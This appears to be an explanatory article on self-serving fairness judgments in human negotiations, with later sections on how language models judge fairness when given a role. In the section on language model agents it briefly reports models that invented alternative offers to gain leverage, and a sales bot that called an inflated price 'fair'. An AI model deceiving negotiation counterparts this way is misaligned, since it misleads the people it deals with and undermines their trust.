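| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all eleven models, the pool tended to collapse sooner when the powerful agent took a larger share of what the others had left (a correlation of −0.86). With only five runs per game, the percentages for individual models are rough, but the overall decline is large. None of the models is among the strongest of late 2026.

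Borah measured overuse, survival and payoffs, but not what each agent considered fair. One measure counts how often an agent took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount. Borah chose equal division as the standard, so an agent that exceeded it might have had a different fairness ideal, a self-serving one or none at all.

Some of the overuse appears to have been bad planning, since even an agent that cared only about its own earnings should have taken far less. In each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains in the pool. Suppose the three weaker agents take $15 each, which leaves $75. If the king takes all of it, it earns $25 and the game ends. If it takes $15, it earns $20 and the pool refills, so it can earn $240 over 12 rounds. GPT-4o-mini's kings took an average of 96% of what was left, and their pools lasted only one round.

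Restraint is just as ambiguous. In a GPT-4o game that lasted to the end, the king took very little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one, when there were no later rounds to protect. Patient self-interest could produce this pattern without any concern for fairness.

A group can also preserve a resource while dividing it unequally. If four agents take the sustainable amount in equal shares, the boss takes 20% of what remains after the other three have taken theirs. GPT-5's bosses took 37% of the remainder on average, yet the pool survived every run. The bosses may or may not have considered their larger share fair.

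These games meet part of the requirement for a role-reversal test because the same model plays every role. But differences in behaviour between kings and subordinates don't show that they judged fairness differently, because they had different choices. A subordinate could take at most $30 and chose without seeing what the others took, while the king chose last and could take everything that was left. To detect a self-serving judgment, an experimenter would have to ask each agent privately what all four should take, then compare the answers across roles and with the same model's answers outside the game.

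## Evidence from real negotiations

Most participants in the bargaining experiments were students with only a few dollars or a course grade at stake. Union leaders and diplomats negotiate over much larger sums, often have years of practice, and answer to members or voters. Experience might teach them to see a dispute from both sides, or pressure from their own side might make them more partisan than the students. Researchers have looked for self-serving fairness judgments in two such disputes, over teachers' pay in Pennsylvania and over how countries should share the cost of limiting climate change.

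### Comparable school districts

A teachers' union and a school board may agree that their district should pay what comparable districts pay, but disagree about which districts are comparable. Suppose six neighbouring districts pay average salaries of $24,000, $25,000 and so on up to $29,000. If the board compares itself with the three that pay least and the union with the three that pay most, the board will think $25,000 is fair and the union will think $28,000 is. Both can defend their lists, because any two districts are alike in some respects and different in others.

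Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996), in *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, tested whether real negotiators choose comparisons in a self-serving way. According to Scientific American, they wrote to all the school board presidents and teachers' union heads in Pennsylvania and asked for a fair list of comparable towns nearby. The unions listed districts with higher teacher salaries than the boards did. Strike activity was also higher where the salary gap between the two lists was larger.

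Unlike Dora and Felix, who hold different principles, these unions and boards could reach incompatible claims from the same principle. The lists also suggest that experience doesn't remove the self-serving tendency, since the people who wrote them led organizations that regularly bargain over pay.

Scientific American describes the link with strikes differently, reporting that little overlap between the lists strongly predicted an eventual strike. Overlap is a poorer measure of disagreement than the salary gap, because two lists with no district in common can still have the same average salary and so support the same pay claim.

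### Other explanations for the strikes

Autor lists several possible limitations of the study, including strategic answers and the influence of some third factor. The leaders sent their lists to researchers and not to each other, so a slanted list could not directly win them a concession. But a union leader who has spent months citing the same rich suburbs in negotiations may also cite them to researchers, whatever she privately thinks. We therefore can't tell from the lists whether the leaders sincerely held biased views or were repeating their bargaining positions.

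The two sides may also have known different facts. A union leader might hear about pay mostly from colleagues in districts with strong unions, while a board president might hear about it mostly from boards that have kept their budgets down. If both listed the districts they knew best, the union leader's list would include higher-paying districts than the board president's, even if neither was favouring their own side.

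A third factor could explain why strikes were more common where gaps were wider. Union members who expect a large raise may push their leader both to cite high-paying districts and to call a strike. Large differences in pay between nearby districts could also widen the gap. In the example above, the two lists differ by $3,000, but if the six neighbours had paid between $26,000 and $27,000, in equal steps, the same selective choice would have produced a gap of only $600. These pay differences might themselves cause strikes, because they make it harder for each side to guess what the other will accept.

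Strikes may also change the lists. After a bitter strike, both sides have rehearsed their arguments and may believe them more firmly. But in Thompson and Loewenstein's laboratory simulation of a teachers' dispute, participants disagreed less about a fair salary if they gave their views after bargaining. A past strike could therefore make a gap look larger or smaller than it was when the talks began.

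That simulated dispute removes several of these doubts. Both sides had the same information, and among pairs who gave their views privately before the talks, wider gaps between those views were still associated with longer strikes. The role-timing experiments also address third factors such as stubbornness, although the effect of timing on settlement was much smaller in a replication.

Researchers cannot estimate from laboratory experiments how many of Pennsylvania's strikes were due to bias. They would need lists of comparable districts collected before each round of talks, and a neutral baseline to compare them with. For example, they could give school administrators from another state the same data on every district and ask which ones are comparable.

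### Which climate rule each side supports

Climate negotiators don't share even a general principle. Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2009), in *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations*, compared four rules that dominate the debate:

- Equal emissions per person. A country with 10% of the world's population gets 10% of the emission permits.
- Equal percentage cuts. A country with 10% of current emissions gets 10% of the permits.
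- Polluter pays. A country with 10% of emissions bears 10% of the cost of reducing them.
- Ability to pay. A country with 10% of the world's income bears 10% of the cost.

The rule for dividing emission cuts can matter far more than the size of the overall cut. Suppose a rich country has 20% of the world's population, 50% of its emissions and 60% of its income, and the world has to reduce emissions from 100 units to 85. Under equal percentage cuts, the rich country gets 42.5 permits and has to cut or buy permits for the other 7.5 units it emits. Under equal emissions per person, it gets 17 permits and is 33 units short, more than twice the reduction the whole world has to make. The other countries get 68 permits for their 50 units of emissions and can sell the surplus. The rich country would bear half the total cost if countries paid in proportion to their emissions, and 60% if they paid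 in proportion to their income.

Lange and colleagues projected what each rule would cost four parties in 2020: the European Union, the United States, Russia, and the G77/China, a negotiating group of developing countries. In 2004, they also emailed about 1,500 people involved in climate policy to ask how strongly each party supported each rule, but only 230 took part. The table compares the cheapest rule for each party with the rule that respondents most often thought it supported to a high or very high degree.

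| Party | Cheapest rule for it | Respondents who saw strong support for that rule | Rule most often seen as strongly supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Polluter pays | 78.2% | Polluter pays (78.2%) |
| G77/China | Equal emissions per person | 59.5% | Ability to pay (65.5%) |
| Russia | Equal percentage cuts | 54.3% | Equal percentage cuts (54.3%) |
| United States | Ability to pay | 29.8% | Equal percentage cuts (60.8%) |

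In the statistical analysis, perceived support from the European Union, Russia and the United States was lower for rules that cost them more, but this pattern did not appear for the G77/China. The American result is less convincing than it sounds, because respondents least often thought the United States supported the rule that was cheapest for it, and perceived support rises with cost among its three cheapest rules. The overall relationship seems to depend on the most expensive rule, equal emissions per person, for which 35.7% of respondents saw strong American support, against an average of 43.9% for the other three.

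Lange and colleagues note that the ability-to-pay rule has a low cost for the United States only because they assumed rapid growth in developing countries up to 2020. At the incomes of the time, it would have cost the United States substantially more. Developing countries have more reason to support the polluter-pays rule if it counts emissions since 1860 rather than only current ones. Both explanations are plausible, but being able to choose the measure of cost makes the theory hard to refute, because a position that contradicts self-interest on one measure may fit it on another.

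Respondents were also judging what the parties supported, not what was fair. Anyone who assumed that countries argue from self-interest would have given answers that fit the theory, whatever the countries had said. Only about ten respondents lived in the United States and two in Russia, so the answers about those countries came almost entirely from outsiders. Respondents also tended to see more support for rules they preferred. Still, their answers had some basis in fact. The American support they perceived for equal percentage cuts, for instance, is consistent with the country's demand that major developing countries take part in the Kyoto agreement, which the United States refused to ratify.

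Even an accurate record of what countries support would not show whether they believe in it. *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations*, an earlier version of the study by Lange, Löschel and colleagues, assumed that parties use equity arguments purely as tactics. The 2009 version allows for both deliberate and unconscious distortion, and its data fit both. Support for a rule that helps others is not clear evidence of sincerity either. In the earlier version, respondents thought that the European Union strongly supported exempting poor countries from cuts until their incomes rose. This exemption would have cost the European Union much less than the United States or Russia, so the European Union could appear fair at little expense by supporting it.

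### Judging one's own side

Lange and colleagues also asked what motivated each party to support its most important rule. Of all respondents, 93.5% thought material self-interest played an important role for the United States, but only 62.7% thought so for the European Union. Yet the European Union's perceived support for the rules followed their cost exactly.

Respondents were about 20 percentage points less likely to see self-interest behind their own group's position than respondents from the other group were. Among respondents from the European Union, 51.9% saw self-interest behind the EU's position, compared with 70.8% of those from the G77/China. For the G77/China's position, the figures were 75.3% among its own respondents and 96.8% among those from the EU.

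This is stronger evidence of a self-serving judgment than the match between rules and costs, because both groups judged the same positions. But they judged motives rather than which division is fair, and insiders may know more about why their side holds its position. The difference remained after Lange and colleagues controlled for respondents' personal characteristics, but it was not significant in a more complex analysis that they consider less reliable.

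### The same burden without the countries' names

If Americans and Chinese disagree about how to share the burden, national interest may have biased them, or they may have grown up with different ideals of fairness. Researchers can't assign nationality at random, but they can hide which country is which. Kriss, Loewenstein and colleagues (2011) did this in *Behind the veil of ignorance* with 332 American students in Pittsburgh and 292 Chinese students in Beijing.

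The students saw the income per person and growth rate of two parties, one richer and growing slowly, the other poorer and growing fast. They used a slider to choose what they considered a fair division of the cost of solving a shared problem, while a graph showed how each division would affect both parties' incomes. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three versions. In one, the parties were the United States and China and the problem was climate change. In another, they were "Country A" and "Country B" with a different environmental problem. In the third, they were two neighbouring farmers. The economic consequences were the same in every version.

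The table gives the average share of the cost that students thought was fair for China, or for Country B, which had China's figures. The non-citizens were students at the American university, about 30 in each version.

| Students | Fair share for China | Fair share for Country B |
|---|---|---|
| American | 41.7% | 33.9% |
| Chinese | 26.3% | 33.6% |
| Non-citizens at the American university | 33.2% | 38.1% |

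The Americans and the Chinese differed by 15.4 percentage points when they knew which countries were involved and by 0.3 when they didn't. If the answers about Country B serve as a neutral baseline, naming the countries moved the Americans 7.8 points in their own favour and the Chinese 7.3 points in theirs, so neither side was clearly more biased. The non-citizens' judgment of China's fair share was also close to this baseline.

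The experiment removes two doubts about the climate survey. The students answered for themselves, and they had nothing to gain by exaggerating because they weren't bargaining. The near-identical answers about Country B also make it unlikely that a general cultural difference in ideals of fairness caused the disagreement.

But the versions differed in more than the names, because students who read about China and the United States could draw on facts they already knew, such as past emissions, which the scenario left out. If American and Chinese students had learned different facts, they might have disagreed without any bias in how they weighed them. Two results suggest national loyalty also played a part. Americans who described themselves as very patriotic gave more self-serving answers. Chinese students gave China a smaller share of the cost when the slider started at the end that favoured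 China, but the starting point had no such effect in the disguised versions.

Kriss and colleagues also calculated how often a randomly chosen American and Chinese student would have compatible views, meaning that neither would have to concede anything to reach agreement. On their index, 1 means that students from different countries are as likely to be compatible as students from the same country. The index was 0.54 with the countries' real names, 0.95 for Countries A and B, and 0.87 for the farmers. They take the higher values as a sign that agreement could be very frequent without the bias.

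Two people whose views come from the same distribution are compatible only half the time, so an index of 0.95 means about 47% of pairs were compatible, up from 27% with the real names. More than half the pairs would still have had to compromise on what they considered fair, even though neither student knew which side was their own.

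## How people interpret an opponent's different view of fairness

When two people disagree about how to divide something fairly, each has to guess why the other disagrees, and the guess affects what they do next. If Dora thinks Felix sincerely believes in equal shares, she may look for a compromise. If she thinks he is taking advantage of her, she may turn down a deal she would otherwise have signed.

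### Naive realism as an argument

Naive realism is the belief that one sees matters as they are, so that people who disagree must be uninformed, irrational or biased. The psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward divided it into three assumptions in 1996, which doc.surf's *Naive realism* summarises. Dora might apply them to her dispute with Felix like this:

1. I see the matter as it is. I did three quarters of the work, so 9,000 of the 12,000 euros is my fair share.
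2. Reasonable people who know the same facts will agree with me.
3. Felix still disagrees, so he must be uninformed, irrational or biased.

Her conclusion about Felix follows from the assumptions above it, but whether those are true depends on the kind of disagreement.

Suppose Dora and Felix are both biased, and neutral judges all put Dora's fair share halfway between the two partners' figures. Dora doesn't see the matter as it is, and reasonable people don't agree with her, but she is still right to conclude that Felix is biased. Her mistake is to blame him for the whole gap, when her own bias accounts for half of it.

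Now suppose the disagreement doesn't come from self-interest. Dora is right about the hours, but reasonable people who know the hours can still choose a different principle of fairness. Her conclusion about Felix is then false, because he may be as well informed and as impartial as she is.

Naive realism can also lead people to accuse an opponent of bad faith, which is a harsher charge than bias. Felix knows how long he and Dora each worked, so Dora can't attribute his claim to ignorance. If she also considers him sensible, she will expect him to see that she is right, and may decide that he is only pretending to disagree.

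More dialogue may not help opponents agree. In a lecture covered in the Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, Ross said that people overrate dialogue because they expect opponents to agree once they hear how things really are. When the opponents still disagree, people conclude that those opponents are biased.

### Overestimating the distance between the sides

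If people think ideology drives everyone's opinions but their own, they should overestimate how extreme their opponents' views are. Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995) tested this in *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* with two political controversies. One was the 1986 Howard Beach case, in which a car killed a young Black man fleeing a group of white pursuers in New York.

Stanford students (23 liberals, 20 conservatives and 16 who were politically neutral) read a one-page account of the case and rated the truth of 12 statements that reflected badly on either the victim or the pursuers. They also estimated how the liberals and the conservatives would answer on average. In the table, 0 is the view most hostile to the victim and 100 the view most hostile to the pursuers.

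| | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual average | 63 | 54 | 9 |
| Liberals' estimate | 69 | 32 | 37 |
| Conservatives' estimate | 73 | 37 | 36 |
| Neutral students' estimate | 74 | 33 | 41 |

Liberals, conservatives and neutral students all expected the gap between the two sides' views to be at least four times as large as it was. None of the 20 conservatives was as hostile to the victim as people had expected the average conservative to be. Partisans also exaggerated the views of their own side, so dislike of the opponent can't be the whole explanation. The neutral students did no better than the partisans, so a mediator with no stake in a dispute might judge the fair division well and still misjudge how far apart the parties are.

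Students also thought ideology had influenced other people's judgments more than their own. Liberals rated its influence at 4.2 on their own judgments and 5.5 on conservatives', while conservatives rated it at 3.7 on their own and 5.7 on liberals'.

The pattern had exceptions in the other controversy, abortion. Activists on the two sides differed by 2.0 points in their sympathy for women in six abortion scenarios, while one side expected a gap of 3.3 points and the other expected 3.7. But in a second survey, the sides disagreed slightly more than either expected about whether abortion restrictions would have benefits, such as wider use of birth control.

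Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and that some students may have estimated the views of a stereotypical partisan instead of the average one. Partisans may also have played down their own views, in which case the estimates were less wrong than they look. The studies were also about political disagreements, where stereotypes of each side are familiar, whereas Dora has no such stereotype of people who believe in equal shares.

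*Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts* (Lees and Cikara, 2020) reports seven experiments and a survey with 4,282 people. People consistently overestimated how negatively another group viewed what their own group did, but only when the groups were competing. In American politics, people with less accurate estimates were more likely to believe that the other side was obstructing them on purpose. Telling people that their estimates were wrong made them view the other side's motives less negatively, which suggests that the error was one cause of that negative view.

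The exaggeration also seems greatest on the values people care about most. According to *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict*, partisans perceived more disagreement over values central to their own ideology than over those central to their opponents'. Felix might therefore conclude that Dora doesn't care about equality at all, when she only gives it less weight than effort.

### Seeing bias in others

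The bias blind spot is people's tendency to think they are less biased than others. Pronin's *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* traces it partly to naive realism and partly to the trust people place in introspection. When Dora asks herself why she wants 9,000 euros, she finds arguments about hours and no greed. But biases mostly operate outside awareness, so she would find the same thing if she were biased. She can't look into Felix's mind, so she judges him by his demand and notices that it suits his interests, although hers suits her interests just as well.

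FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, a record of replications, lists a 2021 study by Chandrashekar and colleagues in which people again rated themselves as less susceptible to biases than other people, with a large standardised difference of 1.0. FORRT classifies the outcome as mixed because people also rated themselves as less prone to ordinary shortcomings such as procrastination, where the original study had found no difference. This second difference was about a third as large as the first, so general self-flattery is unlikely to explain the whole blind spot.

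These ratings compared people with an average stranger, with whom they had no dispute. In the climate survey by Lange and colleagues, respondents rated the parties to a real dispute, and they too more readily saw self-interest behind the other group's position than behind their own.

### Offers that lose value because of who made them

Suspicion can also make people think less of a proposal because their opponent made it, an effect called reactive devaluation. In *Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002), Israeli Jews rated an actual Israeli peace plan less favourably when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from the Israeli government.

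The effect depended on political views as well as nationality. Maoz and colleagues also attributed a proposal to Israel's government, which was dovish (relatively willing to compromise) at the time. Jewish hawks, who took a harder line, thought the proposal was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not.

People can have good reason to distrust a proposal because of who made it. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) argues that people who are unsure what a proposal is worth can reasonably consider who supports it. Suppose Dora offers Felix 4,000 euros plus all future maintenance fees from the hotel, and she knows the hotel's plans better than he does. Her willingness to give up the fees suggests they are worth little.

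But 4,500 euros in cash is worth 4,500 euros whoever proposes it. Felix could infer from Dora's offer that she might go higher, which would be a sensible reason to hold out. If he turns it down for good only because it came from her, he gets just the 1,000-euro cancellation fee, 3,500 euros less than she offered. Peace plans have many terms of uncertain value, so people who value a plan less because an opponent proposed it may be drawing a reasonable inference, showing bias, or both.

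An opponent's reaction can have a similar effect. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, Israeli Jews judged their own side's concession differently depending on whether they read in a press report that the other side had accepted or rejected it. If ordinary bargaining works the same way, Felix's quick acceptance could make Dora think she had offered too much.

### From perceived bias to conflict

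Kennedy and Pronin (2008), in *When disagreement gets ugly*, tested whether people escalate a conflict because they think their opponent is biased. In one experiment, described in Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases*, participants read a university president's explanation of her position on affirmative action. The more they disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was. The researchers also varied how extreme her position was, but this made no significant difference.

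Other participants considered how to deal with a US senator who opposed them on a policy they cared about. They read a psychological profile that described the senator as either prone to bias or relatively objective. People were more willing to choose competitive tactics, such as attacking the senator's credibility, when the profile described a biased person. Because the researchers controlled which profile people read, this difference is evidence that perceived bias causes people to escalate. However, nearly everyone still preferred cooperation overall, so perceived bias usually weakened that preference without reversing it.

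When participants considered an opponent who had used competitive tactics, they thought this opponent was more biased than a cooperative one, had less hope of a peaceful resolution, and were more inclined to respond aggressively. Kennedy and Pronin call this process a "bias-perception conflict spiral", in which each side's hostile response convinces the other side that its opponent is biased. Their experiments support each step in the spiral, but they don't show how often real negotiations go through the full cycle.

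Pronin, Kennedy and Butsch (2006), in *Bombing versus negotiating*, found a similar effect with more extreme opponents. Participants who read that terrorists were irrational and biased were more likely to favour military action, and less likely to favour diplomacy, than those who read that terrorists were rational. The first group seem to have doubted that terrorists could respond to reason, which is a practical objection to talking to them. The objection is weaker in bargaining over money, because Felix may be willing to accept 5,000 euros even if he is too biased to accept Dora's argument.

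### An exchange that escalates

A disagreement over ideals can start the same process even when neither side is biased at first. Suppose Dora sincerely believes in proportional shares and Felix in equal ones. She opens by offering him 3,500 euros, which she considers generous because his proportional share is 3,000. Felix had planned to ask for 5,500, conceding 500 from his equal share. But her offer is 2,500 euros below that share, so he thinks she is being greedy. To punish her, he asks for 6,500 instead.

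Dora might have believed that Felix cared about equality if he had asked for 6,000. But he asked for 6,500, which is more than half, so she decides that equality was only an excuse and cuts her offer to 2,500. She is now claiming more than three quarters of the money, so Felix decides that her argument about hours was an excuse too.

| Move | By Dora's ideal | By Felix's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Dora offers Felix 3,500 | 500 more than he is due | 2,500 less than he is due |
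| Felix asks for 6,500 | 3,500 more than he is due | 500 more than he is due, as a penalty |
| Dora offers Felix 2,500 | 500 less than he is due, as a penalty | 3,500 less than he is due |

The penalties have put the partners' positions 4,000 euros apart instead of 2,000, although neither partner has changed their mind about what is fair. Both suspicions were wrong at first, but there is now some evidence for them, because both partners have asked for more than their stated principles allow.

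Suspicion could also make agreement impossible. In the linear model of aversion to unfair deals, suppose both partners start with a *b* of 2. Dora would then accept as little as about 6,333 euros and Felix about 4,333, which leaves about 1,333 to bargain over. If people resent a shortfall more when they think it is deliberate, the exchange might raise *b* to 4 for both partners. Dora would then insist on at least 7,400 and Felix on at least 5,000, which together exceed the total by 400. The size of the increase in *b* is invented for this example. Kennedy and Pronin's experiment with the senator measured which tactics people chose, not the least they would accept.

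### When suspicion is justified

Opponents sometimes use fairness as a tactic. In experiments by Gächter and Riedl and by Luhan and colleagues, people often opened by claiming more than they themselves considered fair, so anyone who took opening claims at face value would often have been wrong.

How much suspicion a demand justifies depends on how many sincere people would also make it. Suppose 40% of people in Felix's position use fairness purely as a tactic, and 90% of those ask for equal shares. If half of the sincere people ask for equal shares too, the proportion of such requests that are tactical is

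(0.4 × 0.9)/(0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 55%.

If Dora is a naive realist, she will underestimate how many sincere people disagree with her. If she thinks only 5% of sincere people would ask for equal shares, she will conclude that 92% of the people who ask for them are insincere. She has some reason to suspect Felix, but she is almost certain that he is insincere, when this is only slightly more likely than not.

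One side of a dispute may also be more suspicious than the other. *Defending or Challenging the Status Quo* reports an experiment with 311 people in which challengers of the status quo saw its defenders as less rational than the defenders saw the challengers. The challengers were also more likely to attribute the other side's position to outside influences. This doesn't show that challengers are more biased, since people who defend an arrangement may have more to gain from it.

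### Language model agents

No published experiment appears to have tested whether language model agents attribute bad faith to a counterpart with a different fairness ideal. The closest studies test related abilities, such as modelling what a counterpart wants. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents given information about the other side's preferences modelled them accurately and early in their reasoning, but this did not reliably get them better deals. However, an agent could know that Felix wants 6,000 euros without knowing whether he thinks that amount is fair.

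Psychologists measure people's suspicion with questionnaires about ambiguous behaviour, such as the one in *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (2025). That study used language models to score people's answers, so it doesn't measure how suspicious the models are. If models underrepresent malice, as the title of *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) suggests, they could make the opposite mistake from people and trust a dishonest counterpart too easily.

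Trusting too easily could be expensive, because some agents mislead. *LLM Rationalis* (2025) found that some models invented alternative offers to strengthen their position. In an example from *Used Car Salesbots* (2026), the seller would have accepted $1.29 but asked for $1.95 and called it a "fair price". The buyer did not know the seller's minimum. The study treats the claim as misleading, but the price wasn't necessarily unfair. If the item was worth $2.61 to the buyer, $1.95 would have divided the gain from the sale equally.

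An AI agent's retaliation would not prove that it suspected bad faith, because learning algorithms can mistake behavior that follows a different norm for defection and punish it without any belief about motives. To test for suspicion directly, experimenters could give an agent the same offer from counterparts with different principles of fairness, then ask it privately why each one made the offer. Because the experimenters could set each counterpart's principle and lowest acceptable price, they would know which suspicions were correct, which researchers who study people rarely know.

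## Experiments on language models' fairness judgments from inside a role

A language model, unlike Felix or Dora, can judge one dispute as the plaintiff, as the defendant and as an outsider, in three conversations that share no memory.

### The role gap

Let *P* be the average award that a model calls fair when it has the plaintiff's role, and *D* the average when it has the defendant's role and reads identical materials. The role gap is *P* − *D*. If *N* is the model's average when it has no role, the gap is the sum of two shifts:

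*P* − *D* = (*P* − *N*) + (*N* − *D*)

The plaintiff's role moves the judgment towards the plaintiff by *P* − *N*, and the defendant's role moves it towards the defendant by *N* − *D*.

Suppose a bakery sues a builder who finished its new kitchen three months late. A model judges what compensation would be fair, 200 times in each role and 200 times without a role. Its average answer is 31,000 euros as the bakery, 22,000 as the builder and 24,000 without a role, so the role gap between bakery and builder is 9,000 euros. A panel of people with no stake in the case judges 28,000 euros to be fair.

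| | As the bakery | As the builder |
|---|---|---|
| Average award the model calls fair | 31,000 | 22,000 |
| Shift in its own side's favour from the model's neutral average of 24,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| Shift in its own side's favour from the panel's average of 28,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |

The bakery's role looks more distorting than the builder's when measured against the model's own baseline, but less distorting when measured against the panel's. The model's own baseline is the right one for detecting self-serving judgment, because the model's figure is 4,000 euros below the panel's even when it has no side to favour. That gap reflects a disagreement about standards, though it still matters to anyone who relies on the model.

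The gap can also be negative if a model favours the other party to avoid seeming biased. An average gap of zero over many cases could therefore hide large gaps in both directions.

Running the same prompt many times measures the gap between roles precisely, but only for that case and wording. If the awards in the example typically vary by 10,000 euros from run to run, 200 answers per role are enough to estimate the gap to within about 2,000 euros. But if the gap varies by 8,000 euros between cases, a test on 20 cases can estimate the average gap only to within about 3,700 euros, however many times the model answers each one.

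Researchers studying people divide the gap by the spread of answers, but this can mislead with language models because one model's repeated answers may vary much less than the answers of several hundred law students. On that measure, a gap of $2,000 with a spread of $1,000 would be four times as large as the gap in fairness judgments that Stark and Milyavsky found, although in dollars it is about an eighth of the size. Reporting the gap as a percentage of the neutral award is safer.

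### Reversing the roles

In a role-reversal test on a model, the experimenter starts a new conversation for each role. If the model judged as the bakery and then as the builder in the same conversation, its first figure would still be in its context, and it might repeat that figure for consistency.

The neutral judgment also needs a separate conversation. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a decision-maker cannot stop knowing which party it is and can only try to offset the bias it thinks it has. If an experimenter tells the bakery's delegate to ignore its role, the answer includes a correction of unknown size, so it can't serve as the baseline.

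The experimenter should ask the same question in every version: what award is fair? If the experimenter asks what the bakery should demand, or tells the model to argue the bakery's case, the model may answer with a bargaining position instead of a fairness judgment. The role text should therefore specify only which side the model is on. Another version can include an instruction to advocate for that side, to measure how much the instruction adds to the gap.

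The experimenter also has to vary details that should not matter, because they often do. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models from 2024 for the fairest way to divide items among a few people. When the prompt required a fixed answer format, Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed the same division of six items in 99 of 100 answers, but only 7 times after the order of the items changed. The format alone changed a model's most frequent answer in three to seven of ten problems, depending on the model.

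If the bakery's evidence always comes first in the file, an effect of order could be mistaken for an effect of role. Experimenters therefore need to test each role with the facts in different orders and the question in several wordings. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, varied their prompts more than most. They combined 23 role descriptions, 29 ways of presenting the evidence and 55 ways of asking for a decision, which allows more than 36,000 prompts.

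### Why timing works differently

The human role-timing test relied on people reading the file before they knew their side. Most language models turn each word into a set of numbers that depends only on that word and the words before it. A role given before the file can therefore affect how the model encodes every sentence in it, but if the role comes after the file, the encoding is the same whether the model is assigned the bakery or the builder.

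Assigning the role after the file can still bias a model's answer, because each word of the answer can draw on the role and on every word of the file. A person who learns their side late has a memory of the file and perhaps a settled opinion, but a model can in effect search the file again for facts that help the bakery. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can do this at length.

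Comparing the two timings would therefore distinguish two mechanisms. If the gap appears only when the role comes first, the bias arises while the model reads. If the gap is just as large when the role comes last, the model can produce it entirely by selecting among facts it read before it had a role.

Text close to the question may influence the answer more, so a role stated after the file could produce the larger gap simply because it is more recent. To rule this out, the experimenter could state the role twice in every conversation. Half of the conversations would state it once before the file and once after, and the other half would state it twice after. The model would then read the role just before the question in both versions. The role should also appear in the same kind of message each time, since models may give more weight to a developer's opening instructions than to a user's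 later remarks.

Copying the human procedure exactly would show less. The participants who learned their roles late had already stated what was fair. If two copies of a model do the same, they have read identical text, so any gap between their judgments is random variation, and the experimenter has measured only the neutral baseline. The experimenter learns more by then telling each copy its role and asking again. Babcock and colleagues expected people's early judgments to persist after they learned their roles. A model might also keep its first figure, because that figure is in the conversation, or it might generate reasons to revise it.

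### Dividing items as a bystander and as a party

Hosseini and Khanna came closest to testing whether a fairness judgment changes when roles are reversed. In two of their problems, a model divided four items among three people who valued them differently, with each person's values adding up to 100. The model judged first as a bystander, then as the second person and, in another version, as the third.

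The table gives the value of that person's own items in the model's most frequent answer, first with the model as a bystander and then with the model in that person's place.

| Model | Problem 1, second person | Problem 1, third person | Problem 2, second person | Problem 2, third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93, then 48 | 20, then 25 | 40, then 40 | 52, then 97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93, then 93 | 20, then 20 | 20, then 20 | 97, then 97 |
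| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48, then 48 | 43, then 23 | 60, then 40 | 52, then 54 |
| GPT-4o | 48, then 48 | 43, then 52 | 60, then 20 | 52, then 54 |

The changes from 52 to 54 involve the same item, which is worth slightly more in the second version of the problem. In the other comparisons, taking a person's place raised that person's share three times, lowered it four times and left it unchanged seven times.

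Hosseini and Khanna describe some of the results as self-sacrifice, but in three of the four reductions nobody benefited. In those three, the model left out an item that, as a bystander, it had given to the person whose place it now took. Gemini, for instance, discarded an item worth 45 to that person. Only GPT-4o gave up an item for another person's benefit, and that item was worth 40 to the model and 43 to the recipient. These models often made errors of logic and arithmetic, so some of the changes may reflect poor problem-solving rather than a view of fairness.

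The design isolates the effect of role on a fairness judgment, at least in the first problem, where the items and values stayed the same. The results are still weak evidence, and role effects of this size could easily be noise. There were only two problems, and just reordering the items or people changed the most frequent answer for every model except GPT-4o.

People showed no clear role effect in these problems either. In an earlier experiment by Herreiner and Puppe, 28% of people proposed the division that gave the second person 60 when they judged as bystanders, and 34% when they were that person, but the difference was not significant. Everyone answered both versions in one questionnaire, so some may have noticed the similarity and kept their answers consistent.

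### Stricter standards for one's own share

A model can look self-interested without a role gap. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) put models in the place of one of four pirates who had divided ten items of treasure. It compared the models' answers with those 150 people had given to the same questions for an earlier benchmark. In one example, the pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and their own items at $73. That is more than a quarter of the total, but the pirate might still prefer another pirate's bundle.

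People who could see everyone's items called their own share acceptable 73% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the comparison, did so 30% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 25%. Most models applied a stricter standard than people. They usually rejected a division if they preferred another pirate's bundle to their own, and nearly always accepted it otherwise.

The difference depended on the question. Other participants could instead keep their items or swap with another pirate, and Han and colleagues counted keeping them as a judgment that the share was fair. People kept their items 31% of the time, GPT-5.6-Terra 26% and DeepSeek-R1 46%. Changing "acceptable" to "fair" in the first question also made models say yes less often. An experimenter who used different wordings for different roles could easily create a gap between roles by accident.

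Some participants could also see how much the other pirates valued each bundle. When a swap would benefit both sides, every model swapped more than 80% of the time, while people did so less than half the time. Most models never made a swap that helped another pirate but left them worse off, while a substantial fraction of people did. Refusing such a swap shows little about what a pirate thinks is fair, because a pirate can keep a bundle it considers more than its fair share.

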